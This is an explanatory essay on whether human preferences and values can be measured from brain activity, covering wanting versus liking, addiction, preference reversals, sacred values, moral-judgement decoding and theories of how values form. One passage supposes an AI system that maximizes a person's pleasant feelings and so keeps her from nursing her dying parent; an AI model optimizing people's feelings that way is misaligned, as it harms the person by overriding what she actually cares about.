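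Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, reexamined the case and doubted that the stimulation gave B-19 much pleasure. Heath never quoted B-19 as saying that it felt good. The stimulation made him want sex and more stimulation, but it was no substitute for sex. Berridge and Kringelbach interpret this as "wanting" without much "liking".

Modern patients are easier to interpret because doctors recorded what they said. In a 2008 study by Schlaepfer and colleagues, depressed patients with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens usually couldn't tell whether the current was on, and they felt no pleasure from it. One man noticed no change, but remarked that he was in Cologne, had never seen its cathedral and planned to go. He went the next day. A woman said she would like to take up bowling again, which she had last enjoyed 12 years earlier.

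Berridge and Kringelbach leave open whether some electrodes cause pleasure, but a few clearly do. *The origin of pleasant sensations* reviewed 10,106 stimulations in 329 patients with epilepsy, who had electrodes implanted to locate the source of their seizures. Thirteen of the stimulations, in nine patients, produced pleasant sensations, while 111 produced unpleasant emotions. Stimulation can therefore cause pleasure but rarely does, and a patient who keeps pressing a button to receive it may not be enjoying it.

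### Addiction

Robinson and Berridge use the distinction to explain addiction. In their theory, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people more sensitive to drugs and to cues that predict them. The cues then trigger increasingly strong urges, while the pleasure of the drug stays the same or declines. The heightened sensitivity can last for years, so a person may relapse long after withdrawal has ended. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol use disorder came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

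In another experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The dose was too low for them to feel anything, and they said both buttons gave a placebo. They often insisted they were pressing the two equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Their choices showed a preference for cocaine that they didn't feel or report.

Robinson and Berridge are defending their own theory, and other researchers explain addiction differently. George Koob and colleagues argue that people with an addiction take drugs mainly to escape the distress of withdrawal. If this is true of the smoker, she chooses the cigarette because it gives her real relief, which a measure of pleasure might miss. If Robinson and Berridge are right, her urge is much stronger than any benefit would justify. Both explanations could be partly true, since withdrawal may also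 strengthen the urge.

People can also act out of habit. Robinson and Berridge retell a story from the psychologist Edwin Guthrie, who was telling a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid a smoke. The visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking. He had lit a cigarette automatically after finishing the apple, so lighting it was poor evidence of what he wanted or liked.

### Choosing more pain

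Economists face a similar problem with the word "utility". In *Back to Bentham?* (1997), Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin distinguished *decision utility*, the weight an outcome has in a person's choice, from *experienced utility*, how good or bad the outcome feels when it happens. Modern economists usually infer utility from choices, whereas Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century philosopher who made the term famous, used it to mean pleasure and pain.

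Kahneman and colleagues showed in 1993 that people's choices can diverge from their feelings even without addiction. Volunteers held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. They held the other hand in water at the same temperature for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which still hurt but less. When they had to repeat one of the trials, 69% chose the longer one.

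Suppose the pain was 8 out of 10 during the first minute and 6 during the extra half-minute. If experienced utility is intensity multiplied by time, the totals are

short trial: 8 × 60 = 480

long trial: 8 × 60 + 6 × 30 = 660

The long trial includes all the pain of the short one plus 30 more seconds of it. But people tend to judge a past experience by its worst moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. The average pain of the worst and final moments is 8 for the short trial and 7 for the long one, so people remember the long trial as less bad.

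"Wanting" is narrower than decision utility, which includes anything that influences a choice, such as a craving, a forecast or a memory. The volunteers chose on the basis of a misleading memory, not a craving for cold water. Measuring their pain during the two trials with a scanner would have indicated a preference for the short one, but measuring their memories would have indicated the long one and predicted their choices better.

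### When the question changes the answer

Choices can also conflict with other choices. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets such as these:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Otherwise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | Lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | Lose $2 | $3.94 |

People often chose a safe bet over a long shot, yet often put a higher price on the long shot when they had to price each bet separately. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same *preference reversals* among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding in 1979, but the reversals persisted when they used real money.

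Amos Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman concluded in 1990 that most reversals happen because people overprice the long shot. People give extra weight to the size of the prize when they have to answer in dollars, because the prize is also in dollars. This suggests that choices are more trustworthy than prices in this case, but not necessarily in general. A decoder trained on prices and another trained on choices could each be perfectly accurate and still rank the two bets in opposite orders. The brain data might not show which ranking is the true preference either, since bidding for milkshakes and simply looking at them involved partly different regions.

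When nothing is at stake, people also usually say they would pay more for something than they really do pay, a tendency known as *hypothetical bias*. The bias is larger for public goods such as national parks than for things with a market price, according to *Altruism costs*. This makes surveys a less reliable way to learn what clean air is worth to people.

The bias doesn't always go in the same direction. In *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap in hypothetical and real aversive choices*, Kang and Camerer asked people how much they would pay to avoid eating unpleasant foods. Real bids were about 18% higher than hypothetical ones. Kang and Camerer suggest that people underestimate their disgust when they don't have to eat the food. The average real and hypothetical bids for each food were highly correlated (0.91), so the hypothetical bids ranked the foods in nearly the right order even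 though they understated the amounts. For choices between money now and money later, *Congruence of BOLD Response across Intertemporal Choice Conditions* found no significant difference between real and hypothetical rewards.

Kang, Rangel and colleagues (2011), in *Hypothetical and Real Choice Differentially Activate Common Valuation Areas*, scanned people as they made real and hypothetical purchases. Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex and the ventral striatum rose with the value of the goods in both cases, but more steeply when the choices were real. A decoder trained on hypothetical choices could therefore be using the right brain regions. But the same amount of activity would represent a higher value in a hypothetical choice than in a real one, much as a neuron's firing rate can represent different values when the range of offers changes.

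For some decisions, brain activity differs more between real and hypothetical choices. In *Differential neural circuitry and self-interest in real vs hypothetical moral decisions*, people chose between earning money and preventing someone from receiving an electric shock. Real and hypothetical decisions activated a shared network of brain areas, but real ones also activated the amygdala and the anterior cingulate, while hypothetical ones activated areas associated with imagination. A decoder trained only on hypothetical decisions would have no examples of the activity specific to real ones.

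### Leaning towards one option before seeing it

People often have a general preference before they know what is on offer. Someone who prefers pop to jazz might still choose a great jazz record over a bad pop song, but she will probably lean towards pop. *How prior preferences determine decision-making frames and biases in the human brain* (Lopez-Persem, Domenech and Pessiglione, 2016) measured how strongly such leanings affect choices.

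Twenty-four people rated foods, music and magazines, then chose between pairs of items in a brain scanner. Before each series of nine choices, they learned which two categories the items would come from, such as jazz and rock. Each person's preferred category was the one they had rated higher on average. When two items had the same rating, people chose the one from their preferred category about 66% of the time, rather than the 50% expected by chance. They also chose it about a third of a second faster.

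Activity in the ventral striatum and the left hippocampus reflected the strength of this general preference two seconds before the items appeared. The vmPFC showed the same pattern, but only in a more lenient statistical test limited to that region. People already knew the categories, so the scanner was detecting their existing preference rather than a choice they had yet to make. But a decoder could use this early activity to improve its predictions without any information about the items themselves.

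Lopez-Persem and colleagues call this a bias, because it sometimes made people choose an item they had rated lower. Another explanation is that the ratings were noisy. Suppose two songs both have a rating of 60, but one comes from a category with an average of 70 and the other from a category with an average of 50. If a fifth of the variation in ratings within each category is noise, the best estimates of how much the person likes the two songs are

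70 + 0.8 × (60 − 70) = 62

50 + 0.8 × (60 − 50) = 58

She would then be right to choose the song from her preferred category. But a hidden difference in value should influence the whole decision, and the researchers' model fitted the data better when the preferred category only got a head start. The effect was also strongest in quick decisions, as expected from a head start. Noise may explain part of the result, but probably not all of it.

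### Choices that change preferences

Noisy ratings were a more serious problem for research on whether choosing something makes people like it more. In 1956, Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances, choose one of two that they had rated similarly, and then rate them all again. They rated the chosen appliance higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists attributed this to *cognitive dissonance*. They argued that giving up something attractive is uncomfortable, so people persuade themselves that it wasn't so good. For half a century, researchers used versions of this experiment as evidence that choices change preferences.

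Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in 2010 that the standard test of whether choosing changes preferences would show a change even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a woman likes a toaster at 6 and a kettle at 4, but her first ratings are slightly off and she gives both a 5. She then chooses the toaster because she likes it more. When she rates them again, her answers will on average be 6 and 4. The gap has grown from 0 to 2, so the researchers conclude that her choice changed her preferences, when it only revealed a preference that her first ratings didn't show.

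Chen and Risen tested this by having some people rate the items twice before choosing. The items they later chose had also risen between the two ratings, even though the choice hadn't happened yet. Any real effect of choosing has to be larger than this artefact.

Later studies found a real effect. Izuma and colleagues (2010) had people choose between some items before rating them a second time, and between others only afterwards. People lowered their ratings of rejected items more when they had chosen first, and activity in the striatum changed in the same direction. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) prevented existing preferences from influencing the choice by telling participants that they were choosing between holiday destinations that flashed up too quickly to read, when in fact no destinations appeared. Participants then gave higher ratings to the places they believed they had chosen,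 but not when a computer had made the choice. A meta-analysis by Enisman and colleagues (2021) of 43 studies designed to avoid the artefact found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations.

So asking people to make choices in a scanner can slightly alter the preferences researchers are trying to measure. The striatum result also means that brain activity doesn't record what a person wanted before she chose. Researchers could scan people before they make any choices, but they still wouldn't know whether the earlier or the later preference should count. If a student chooses a university almost at random and grows to love it, it would be odd to call her later preference only a mistake.

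### Choosing what to count

Economists, philosophers and psychologists have proposed several ways to define a person's true preference. The approach closest to ordinary economics relies on choices but discards those that result from errors. B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed a version in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). They say that a person unambiguously chooses x over y if she never picks y when x is available, whatever the circumstances. This ranking can't be circular, because if she unambiguously chose x over y, y over z and z over x, she could not pick any of the three when all were on offer. But when her choices between two options conflict, the method doesn't rank them.

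To settle more cases, Bernheim and Rangel allow evidence from psychology and neuroscience to exclude some choices. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left before crossing the road and step in front of a car coming from the right. These visitors don't want to be hit, so their choice to step out doesn't reveal their preference. The approach is appealing because it respects people's own decisions and overrules them only when there is specific evidence of a mistake.

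It is hard to decide what counts as a mistake. The visitors are an easy case because they had false beliefs about the traffic, but a craving doesn't have to involve any false belief. Neuroscientists might show that a cue strengthened someone's urge without increasing her pleasure, but that makes the urge an error only if choices ought to follow expected pleasure. Falling in love also makes one person's face unusually compelling, and few people would exclude every resulting choice from a person's true preferences.

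Using felt experience as the standard avoids this problem, because it ignores choices and counts how people's lives feel to them. The best argument for it is that pleasure and suffering matter to the person who has them, whatever she remembers or chooses. It explains why the longer cold-water trial was worse for most of the volunteers who chose it. It also suits brain measurement, since researchers could in principle track pleasure as it happens, without asking people to remember it.

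But people care about more than how they feel. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give someone any experiences she liked while she floated in a tank. Many people would refuse to plug in, because they want to actually have friends and write books, not just feel as if they do. Someone who nurses a dying parent may be unhappy for months and still be glad she did it. An AI system that maximized her pleasant feelings would try to keep her away from her parent.

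One approach gives priority to the preferences a person endorses after informed reflection. The economist John Harsanyi defended a version of it in 1977, and philosophers have developed others. In reflecting, she can consider pleasure, past choices and moral commitments, and decide how much each matters. This is the only one of these approaches in which her regrets count.

Reflection can lead people to worse choices, though. In a 1993 experiment by Timothy Wilson and colleagues, some students wrote down their reasons for liking or disliking several posters before choosing one to take home. They were more likely than other students to choose a humorous poster over a print of a painting, and a few weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice. They may have chosen humorous posters because it was easier to give reasons for liking them. Different ways of reflecting could also lead to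 different conclusions, so someone would have to decide which to use and when to stop.

Better data can help with each approach by revealing that someone was confused, showing how much she enjoyed something, or helping her know what to expect before she reflects. But they can't show which approach is right, because supporters of all three could agree on every fact about a person's brain and still disagree about what would be best for her. The choice among them is *normative*, meaning it concerns what ought to matter. Whether the data could ever distinguish a person's preferences from her biases is a separate, more technical question.

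### What should the smoker's assistant do?

Suppose the smoker has an AI assistant that orders her groceries and can read her brain perfectly. At breakfast she usually tells it not to buy cigarettes. After lunch, when her colleagues go outside to smoke, she tells it to order a packet.

If the assistant followed Bernheim and Rangel's approach without excluding any of her choices, it would find no unambiguous preference either way. Robinson and Berridge's theory gives it a reason to exclude the lunchtime orders, because the sight of other people smoking triggers urges out of proportion to the pleasure of smoking. If it excluded those orders, it would stop buying cigarettes. But someone who thought she was unrealistic at breakfast, when the craving was weak, could exclude the breakfast instructions instead. The scans would show how strong the craving was at both times, but not which state was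 better for making decisions.

If the assistant went by her feelings, the answer would depend on how far ahead it looked. Suppose the cigarette gives her a pleasure of 2 for five minutes and then regret of −1 for 30 minutes, while going without means a craving of −3 for 20 minutes. The totals for the afternoon are

smoking: 2 × 5 − 1 × 30 = −20

not smoking: −3 × 20 = −60

On these numbers the assistant should order the cigarettes, even though she barely enjoys them. Over several years the answer would probably reverse, because quitting would spare her some illness and many of the cravings and regrets. Quitting would be uncomfortable, though, and cues might still trigger occasional urges long afterwards.

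It seems that she would choose to quit after informed reflection, since she regrets smoking and has been trying to stop for years. But her regret is only evidence of this, not proof, because it might come from knowing what smoking does to her lungs or from her mother's disapproval. Another smoker with the same cravings and information might decide that the pleasure was worth the risk. The assistant would then have to treat the two differently, even if their brains responded identically to every cigarette.

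The assistant could ask her which of these to follow. That may well be the most respectful option, but it gives her answer more authority than her cravings or her enjoyment. Her answer would also depend on when the assistant asked, such as at breakfast or after lunch.

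## Can moral and long-term values be found in brain activity?

A smoker who wants to quit so that she will live to see her grandchildren is acting on a value that will outlast her craving. Neuroeconomists have mostly studied choices about snacks, gambles and small purchases, and a brain region that tracks the worth of a packet of crisps may have nothing to do with honesty or loyalty. Other researchers have scanned people thinking about moral questions and decoded several things from the scans, but so far not what a particular person values.

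### Values people refuse to sell

Psychologists use the term *sacred values* for things some people won't trade for money, though these values don't have to be religious. In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) looked for them in the brains of 32 people (another 11 did the tasks outside the scanner). Participants first read 124 statements one at a time, without having to decide anything. They then chose between the statements in 62 opposing pairs, which ranged from "You are a Pepsi drinker" and its Coke equivalent to "You are willing to kill an innocent human being" and its denial.

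Participants learned only after the scan that they could sell these answers. For each one, they could refuse to sell or name a price between $1 and $100 for switching to the opposite statement, in the same kind of auction that researchers use for snacks. At the end they had to sign a list of their answers, including the ones they had switched. On average, they offered 59% of their answers for sale, and Berns and colleagues treated the rest as sacred. When scanned participants repeated the choices 6 to 14 months later, 96.4% of their sacred values were unchanged. They said they had chosen on the basis of right and wrong for 73% of sacred values, compared with 28% of the answers they had been willing to sell.

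Statements that people later refused to sell produced more activity in the left temporoparietal junction (TPJ), towards the back of the brain, and in the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which earlier studies had linked to retrieving rules. Neither the vmPFC nor the ventral striatum stood out, though both should respond strongly if a sacred value is just something with a very high subjective value. Berns and colleagues concluded that people treat sacred values as rules and don't weigh costs and benefits.

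This is partly a reverse inference, since the TPJ also responds when people think about what others believe. Berns and colleagues strengthened the inference by showing that the left TPJ was more active when the same people made choices they later explained in terms of right and wrong. The money was a weaker test than it looks because participants received the average across all their items, so selling one answer for the full $100 added only about $1.61 ($100 / 62) to their earnings. Some may have refused because the money wasn't worth it, and others may have sold because they thought a signature meant nothing.

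The experiment compares average activity for two kinds of statement, so it doesn't decode anyone's values. The comparison also grouped each sacred statement with its opposite, so activity in the TPJ might suggest that religion is a matter of principle for someone, but it wouldn't show whether she was a believer or an atheist. The right amygdala might help distinguish the two, because it responded most to the sacred statements that participants had rejected.

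Other experiments also suggest that moral choices rely on different brain activity from choices about money or snacks. When researchers fitted models of the same form to people's valuations of money and of human lives, the value of money correlated with activity in the vmPFC and the value of lives with activity in the right TPJ. In *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation*, people made moral and visual choices about the same images. One mathematical model described both kinds of choice well, but harder moral choices and harder visual choices changed activity in the TPJ in opposite directions. A decoder trained on purchases could therefore miss values that a person would never trade for money.

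Researchers don't yet agree on which regions matter for sacred values. In *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values*, 30 supporters of an Al Qaeda associate rated how willing they were to fight and die for various causes. Their ratings averaged 6.6 out of 7 for sacred values and 3.8 for other values. Activity in the inferior frontal gyrus, which overlaps the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, was lower for sacred values, whereas Berns and colleagues had found higher activity in that area on the left side. The two studies used very different tasks, which may explain the conflict. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a review, cautions that studies like the one on willingness to fight deliberately recruit people with extreme views, so their results may not apply to other people.

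### Comparing scans with questionnaires

In a 2011 study, Tobias Brosch and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure how much priority participants gave to self-interest. Those who gave it more priority had a stronger response in the ventral striatum when they had a chance to act selfishly. In 2012, Brosch and colleagues compared judgements of what objects were worth with judgements about values in the everyday sense. Judging objects activated the medial orbitofrontal cortex, while judging values activated the medial prefrontal cortex and the dorsal striatum.

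These studies show that brain activity differs between people who describe their values differently. But the studies measure values with a questionnaire, so a decoder trained on these scans could at best reproduce people's answers.

### Judging what other people do

Most research on morality and the brain concerns judgements of somebody else's behaviour. For *Decoding moral judgments from neural representations of intentions*, Koster-Hale, Saxe and colleagues (2013) scanned 53 adults in three experiments as they read stories about someone causing harm, either on purpose or by accident. In one story, the harm was deliberate if you knew about your cousin's peanut allergy and accidental if you didn't.

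Patterns of activity across the voxels of the right TPJ had an average correlation of about 0.74 for stories of the same kind and about 0.67 for stories of different kinds. This difference is small, but it appeared in all three experiments and in none of the other regions the researchers tested.

The pattern shows whether the harm in the story was intended, but reveals less about the reader's values. Among 29 participants who judged the stories in the scanner, those with more distinct patterns made a larger moral distinction between intentional and accidental harm. The correlation was 0.6, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.3 to 0.8.

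A fourth experiment shows that people can make a moral distinction even when researchers don't detect it in their brain activity. In 16 autistic adults, brain patterns did not differ detectably between the two kinds of harm, yet these participants still judged intentional harm to be much worse. The signal also depends on the type of wrongdoing. In *When minds matter for moral judgment*, Chakroff, Dungan and colleagues (2015) found that brain patterns carried information about intent for harmful acts such as assault but not for "impure" ones such as incest.

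Frederic Hopp and colleagues studied a wider range of moral concerns in *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology* (2023). They used moral foundations theory, according to which people everywhere share a few basic concerns (care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity) but weigh them differently. They scanned 64 people who read short descriptions of behaviour and rated how wrong each behaviour was. Some behaviours violated one of these concerns, while others, such as drinking coffee with a spoon, only broke a convention.

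Moral violations of every kind activated a shared set of regions that people also use to think about other minds, but the finer patterns differed enough for a decoder to identify which kind of violation a person was judging. In UC Santa Barbara's *Moral reasoning displays characteristic patterns in the brain*, Hopp compares this to telling from a scan whether someone is looking at a house or a face. However, a person can recognize that a story is about disloyalty without caring about loyalty, so a devoted soldier and a cynic could both produce the "loyalty" pattern.

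Liberals and conservatives did respond differently to the moral foundations, so the scans contained some information about the person judging. In a later preprint, *A sensitive and specific neural signature robustly predicts graded computations*, Hopp, Youk and colleagues looked for a pattern of brain activity that predicts how wrong someone thinks an act is. This would mean decoding a judgement, which is closer to a value because two people can disagree about the same act. They have also assembled scans of 152 people rating the same descriptions, and other researchers have fine-tuned language models on scans of moral judgements. But many people who sincerely condemn cheating have cheated, so even an accurate decoder of judgements might not show which values guide a person's behaviour.

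### Why lasting values are harder to detect

Loyalty is a *disposition*, a tendency to act, think and feel in certain ways when the situation calls for it. A loyal person is still loyal when she is asleep or thinking about something else, just as salt is still soluble when it is in a cupboard. Neuroscientists generally think that the brain stores lasting tendencies in the connections between neurons, but fMRI and EEG measure activity, so they can detect loyalty only when something has triggered it.

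This makes it hard to find values by recording people at random times. Suppose something engages a woman's loyalty for five minutes a week. She is awake for about 6,700 minutes a week, so an hour of recording would capture less than three seconds of it on average, and the researchers wouldn't know which seconds those were.

Experimenters can try to trigger a value deliberately, but many of the most revealing situations are rare or unethical to create. Berns and colleagues couldn't ask anyone to kill, so they tested whether people would sign a statement saying they were willing to. Situations that test honesty are easier to create. In *Unraveling the neural basis of repeated moral decisions*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly gave people choices between honesty and reward, and tracked their mouse movements to measure how conflicted they were. But whether someone lies for a small sum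 in a laboratory may not predict whether they would lie to their spouse or hide a serious mistake at work. Values also apply to situations a person hasn't faced yet, such as a friend asking them to cover up a crime.

Another approach is to look for stable differences between the brains of people with different values. Comparisons between people usually need large samples, but many of the studies listed in *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts* had between 8 and 40 participants. Even large samples may not be enough. *Emotion regulation capacity lacks a shared neural signature* tested several existing decoders on 730 people from four studies. A decoder for negative emotion responded clearly when people were having such emotions, but the study found no brain pattern common to people who are good at controlling their emotions. Loyalty may turn out differently,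 but success in decoding a temporary state doesn't guarantee success with a lasting trait.

### Where do lasting values come from?

What researchers should measure depends on how the brain acquires values. AI alignment researchers have proposed several accounts of this, and three of them suggest quite different measurements.

Steven Byrnes emphasizes innate drives. He divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, produces innate reactions such as hunger, pain and some basic social feelings. The learning part, which includes the cortex, builds a model of the world. The steering part contains no concept of honesty, but its reactions train the learning part so that some thoughts become appealing and others unpleasant. A child who feels awful when her mother catches her lying may come to dislike the idea of lying.

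If Byrnes is right, researchers would need to know what the innate drives are and which ideas each person's experience has linked to them. The drives may be similar enough across people to study without examining each person separately, and some of that work could be done in animals, but many drives depend on small structures deep in the brain that wearable devices can't reach. The links would differ from person to person, and a scan of the cortex alone might not show how they formed.

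Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's *shard theory* gives a larger role to context. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* describes values as influences on decisions, built up by rewarding experiences and activated by particular situations. For example, if a person enjoys seeing a friend smile, her brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke. Over time she develops a "friendship-shard", which influences her when the friend is nearby. In an interview with Pope, Filan (2023) contrasts coherent optimization with "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

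On this view, there may be no single ranking of values to find. Researchers would have to record people in many everyday situations and learn which influences each situation activates. A brain scanner would be a poor place to do this, because someone lying alone in one encounters few of the cues that normally activate influences such as friendship.

Beren Millidge, who works on neuroscience and machine learning, thinks that values come mostly from language and culture. He suggests that people learn concepts such as fairness from what others say, much as a language model learns them from text. These concepts gain positive or negative associations from the ideas that regularly appear alongside them, and people then use these concepts to work out what they should do. Innate drives matter most when basic needs such as food and safety are at stake. Millidge calls this proposal highly speculative,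 but if it is right, we could learn most of the content of human values from text and conversation, and brain recordings would mainly help to show which values actually influence a particular person.

Each account has some evidence for it. In a 2013 experiment, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that a lever signalled an unpleasantly strong dose of salt, and the rats learned to avoid it. When the researchers then used drugs to make the rats crave salt, the rats immediately approached the lever, although they had never enjoyed what it signalled. An innate drive had changed the appeal of a learned cue without any new reward, as Byrnes would expect. This result is hard to explain if past rewards alone determine what a cue is worth. But it doesn't refute Pope and Turner, because they also think people plan using a learned model of the world.

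Habits fit shard theory well. At breakfast the smoker tells her assistant not to buy cigarettes, and after lunch she orders some, so her wishes seem to depend on her surroundings. Millidge can point to people who change their values after reading a book or moving to another country, and to language models that can discuss moral questions in detail without having had a body. But twin studies suggest that political attitudes are partly heritable, which culture alone can't easily explain. Genes might affect temperament, though, and so make some ideas more attractive without specifying any opinion.

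Brain imaging studies of morality don't help much in choosing between the three accounts, because all three predict that loyalty and fairness will produce different patterns in an adult's brain, and that people with different political views will respond differently. Researchers would learn more by following people over time to see whether a change in rewards, surroundings or culture comes before a change in values.

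### Working out one value from another

Researchers may not need to observe every value if some of them follow from others. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that human values have a rational structure, in which people value many things because those things lead to something more basic, and that an AI system could use this structure to infer values it has never observed. For example, he has never had a scorpion in his bedroom, so nothing he has done shows that he would mind one, but anyone can predict that he would because a scorpion threatens his health.

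He gives a formula for this. The value of an outcome *o* is its intrinsic value, r(o), plus its expected effect on everything else the person cares about. For one other outcome *x*, we can write it as

V(o) = r(o) + [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)]

where P is the probability according to the person's own beliefs. Suppose that Miriam gives having flu a value of −100 and not having it a value of 0. She believes that a vaccine would cut her risk from 15% to 5%, and the injection itself has a value of −2 because it hurts. The vaccine is then worth

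−2 + (−100 − 0) × (0.05 − 0.15) = −2 + 10 = 8

so she should want it. If she believed that she was already immune, the second term would be zero and she wouldn't. An observer who knows how she feels about flu and what she believes can predict both cases without ever seeing her choose.

Even a perfect reading of 8 for the vaccine wouldn't show whether Miriam wants to avoid flu, protect her elderly father or keep a job that requires vaccination. These explanations would lead to different predictions if the law changed and her job no longer required the vaccine. De Font-Reaulx criticizes utility functions and inverse reinforcement learning for the same omission, because a single number can't represent why someone values something.

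He says that neuroscience provides overwhelming support for this structure, because many studies explain motivation as a calculation of expected value. That is too strong, given Hayden and Niv's doubts about whether animals normally assign values to their options at all. The brain data on sacred values don't fit the formula neatly either. Suppose a woman refuses to tell one lie even if it would stop other people from telling five. If every lie has a value of −1, the formula gives her lie a value of −1 + 5 = 4, so she should tell it. We could fix this by giving her own lies a much lower intrinsic value than other people's, but we would have to learn this about her directly, because we couldn't infer it from her dislike of lies in general.

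The method therefore seems most promising for values that people hold as a means to something else. It still needs good information about a few basic values and a great many beliefs, and any mistakes in those beliefs carry over to the values it infers. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who values smoking only because she wrongly thinks it is harmless. He leaves open whether an AI system should follow her actual values or the ones she would have if she knew the facts.

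### Would decoding inner speech help?

Researchers can partly decode language from brain activity, which might seem to avoid many of these problems. In 2023, Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues used fMRI to reconstruct the gist of stories that people heard or imagined. Their original decoder needed many hours of scans from each person, but in 2025 Tang and Huth adapted it to new people with about an hour of scanning. That year, Erin Kunz and colleagues used electrodes implanted in the motor cortex to decode sentences that four people with paralysis silently said to themselves. Accuracy was at best 74% with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. The participants mostly imagined sentences that the researchers had given them, and the technology still makes substantial errors with free-flowing inner speech.

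Even a perfect decoder would produce statements, and people can say things to themselves without meaning them. After lunch the smoker might think "I really have to stop" and then "one more won't hurt". She might also be rehearsing an argument with her sister or remembering a line from a film. An observer would have to decide which of these sentences expressed her values, just as if she had said them aloud.

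Private thoughts could be more honest than speech, since people have less reason to impress anyone. A decoder might detect that a rater who praised an answer was thinking "this is nonsense". But people can also be wrong about their own values. In a 2012 experiment, Lars Hall and colleagues gave 160 people a survey about moral issues, then secretly reversed some of the statements so that participants' answers appeared to support the opposite view. When participants went back over their answers, 69% accepted at least one of two reversed statements, and many gave coherent arguments for the view they had originally rejected. Decoding their inner speech as they argued might well have revealed the same arguments.

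Decoded language could be more useful for finding out why someone wants something. If it shows that Miriam is thinking about her father while she waits for her injection, that supports one of the three explanations for why she wants the vaccine. A value signal of 8 couldn't support one explanation over the others. In most cases, though, asking her would be much easier.

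## Are preferences states of the brain at all?

A researcher who scans Miriam to find out why she wants her vaccine assumes that her desire for it is a state of her brain that a good enough instrument could detect. Some economists reject this assumption and say that a preference is only a pattern in a person's choices. Philosophers have variously argued that a preference is a state of mind, the product of one particular brain system, or whatever best makes sense of the person as a whole. What a scan could show, even in principle, depends on which of these views is right.

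### A summary of choices

*The Case for Mindless Economics* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) makes the boldest argument for treating preferences as patterns of choice. On this view, saying that a woman prefers tea to coffee just means that she takes tea when she could have either. *Neuroeconomic Foundations of Economic Choice* (Fehr and Rangel) explains that economists can describe someone who chooses consistently as if she were maximizing a utility function, which gives each option a number. Those numbers don't have to exist anywhere inside her.

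This suits much of economics, which studies how large numbers of people respond to price changes and rarely needs to know what any of them is thinking. It also follows from how economists use their terms. If "risk aversion" means a pattern of turning down gambles, then only choices can reveal it. Gul and Pesendorfer, quoted in Noahpinion (2015), say that no physiological examination could identify a person's risk aversion. They also say that if a theory built on other evidence predicts new choices, economists can test it on choices, and if it doesn't, it adds nothing. Bet On It's *A Verdict on Mindless Economics* argues that they take this too far but accepts the principle behind it, since a study of cats can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers.

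A brain scan is then, by definition, irrelevant to what someone prefers. It might still predict her next choice, as a weather forecast might predict whether she takes an umbrella, but it couldn't reveal a preference behind the choice.

In *The case for mindful economics*, Camerer points out that nobody can refute a definition, so he disputes Gul and Pesendorfer's factual claim that neuroeconomists had no example of measuring something like risk aversion with a brain scan. Camerer and his colleagues had studied ambiguity aversion, a reluctance to bet when the odds are unknown. They estimated it from people's choices and found that less averse people had less activity in the right orbitofrontal cortex. They extended this trend to zero activity and predicted a score of 0.85 for patients with damage to that area. When such patients later made choices, their score was 0.82.

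One close match is not much evidence, and the researchers needed choices to set up the scale. Gul and Pesendorfer could say that the patients' choices, rather than the scans, showed what they preferred. Still, scans of one group had predicted how a different group would choose.

Mistakes are harder to explain on their view. In Bernheim and Rangel's example, American visitors to Britain look the wrong way before crossing the road, even though they don't want to be hit. Gul and Pesendorfer suggest that crossing only when no car is coming may not be a strategy available to the visitors. Camerer finds this strained, because the visitors are able to turn their heads. Psychologists have studied errors in which a well-practised response occurs before a slower, correct one. People make fewer of these errors with practice and more when they are tired or have too much on their minds, so Camerer expects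 visitors talking on the phone to look the wrong way more often. It is hard to see why a phone call would make a strategy unavailable.

Bernheim himself took a more cautious line on neuroeconomics in 2009. Economists usually want to know how choices respond to something they can observe, such as a tax. Suppose the tax changes brain activity and brain activity changes choices:

brain activity = g(tax)

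choice = f(brain activity) = f(g(tax)) = h(tax)

Economists can estimate h from records of taxes and purchases without measuring the brain activity in between. Bernheim thought that brain data could still help in some places, but he didn't expect a revolution. This method needs data on past choices, though, and Camerer notes that there are none for a truly new product.

### A state of mind

Most people would say that the woman takes tea *because* she prefers it. If preferring tea just means taking it, her preference can't explain her choice. The philosopher Daniel Hausman treats a preference as a person's comparison of two options, taking into account everything she considers relevant. A preference leads to a choice only when combined with her beliefs. His example is Romeo, who kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead. Juliet was alive, so he could have lived with her, but his choice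 doesn't show that he preferred death to life with her.

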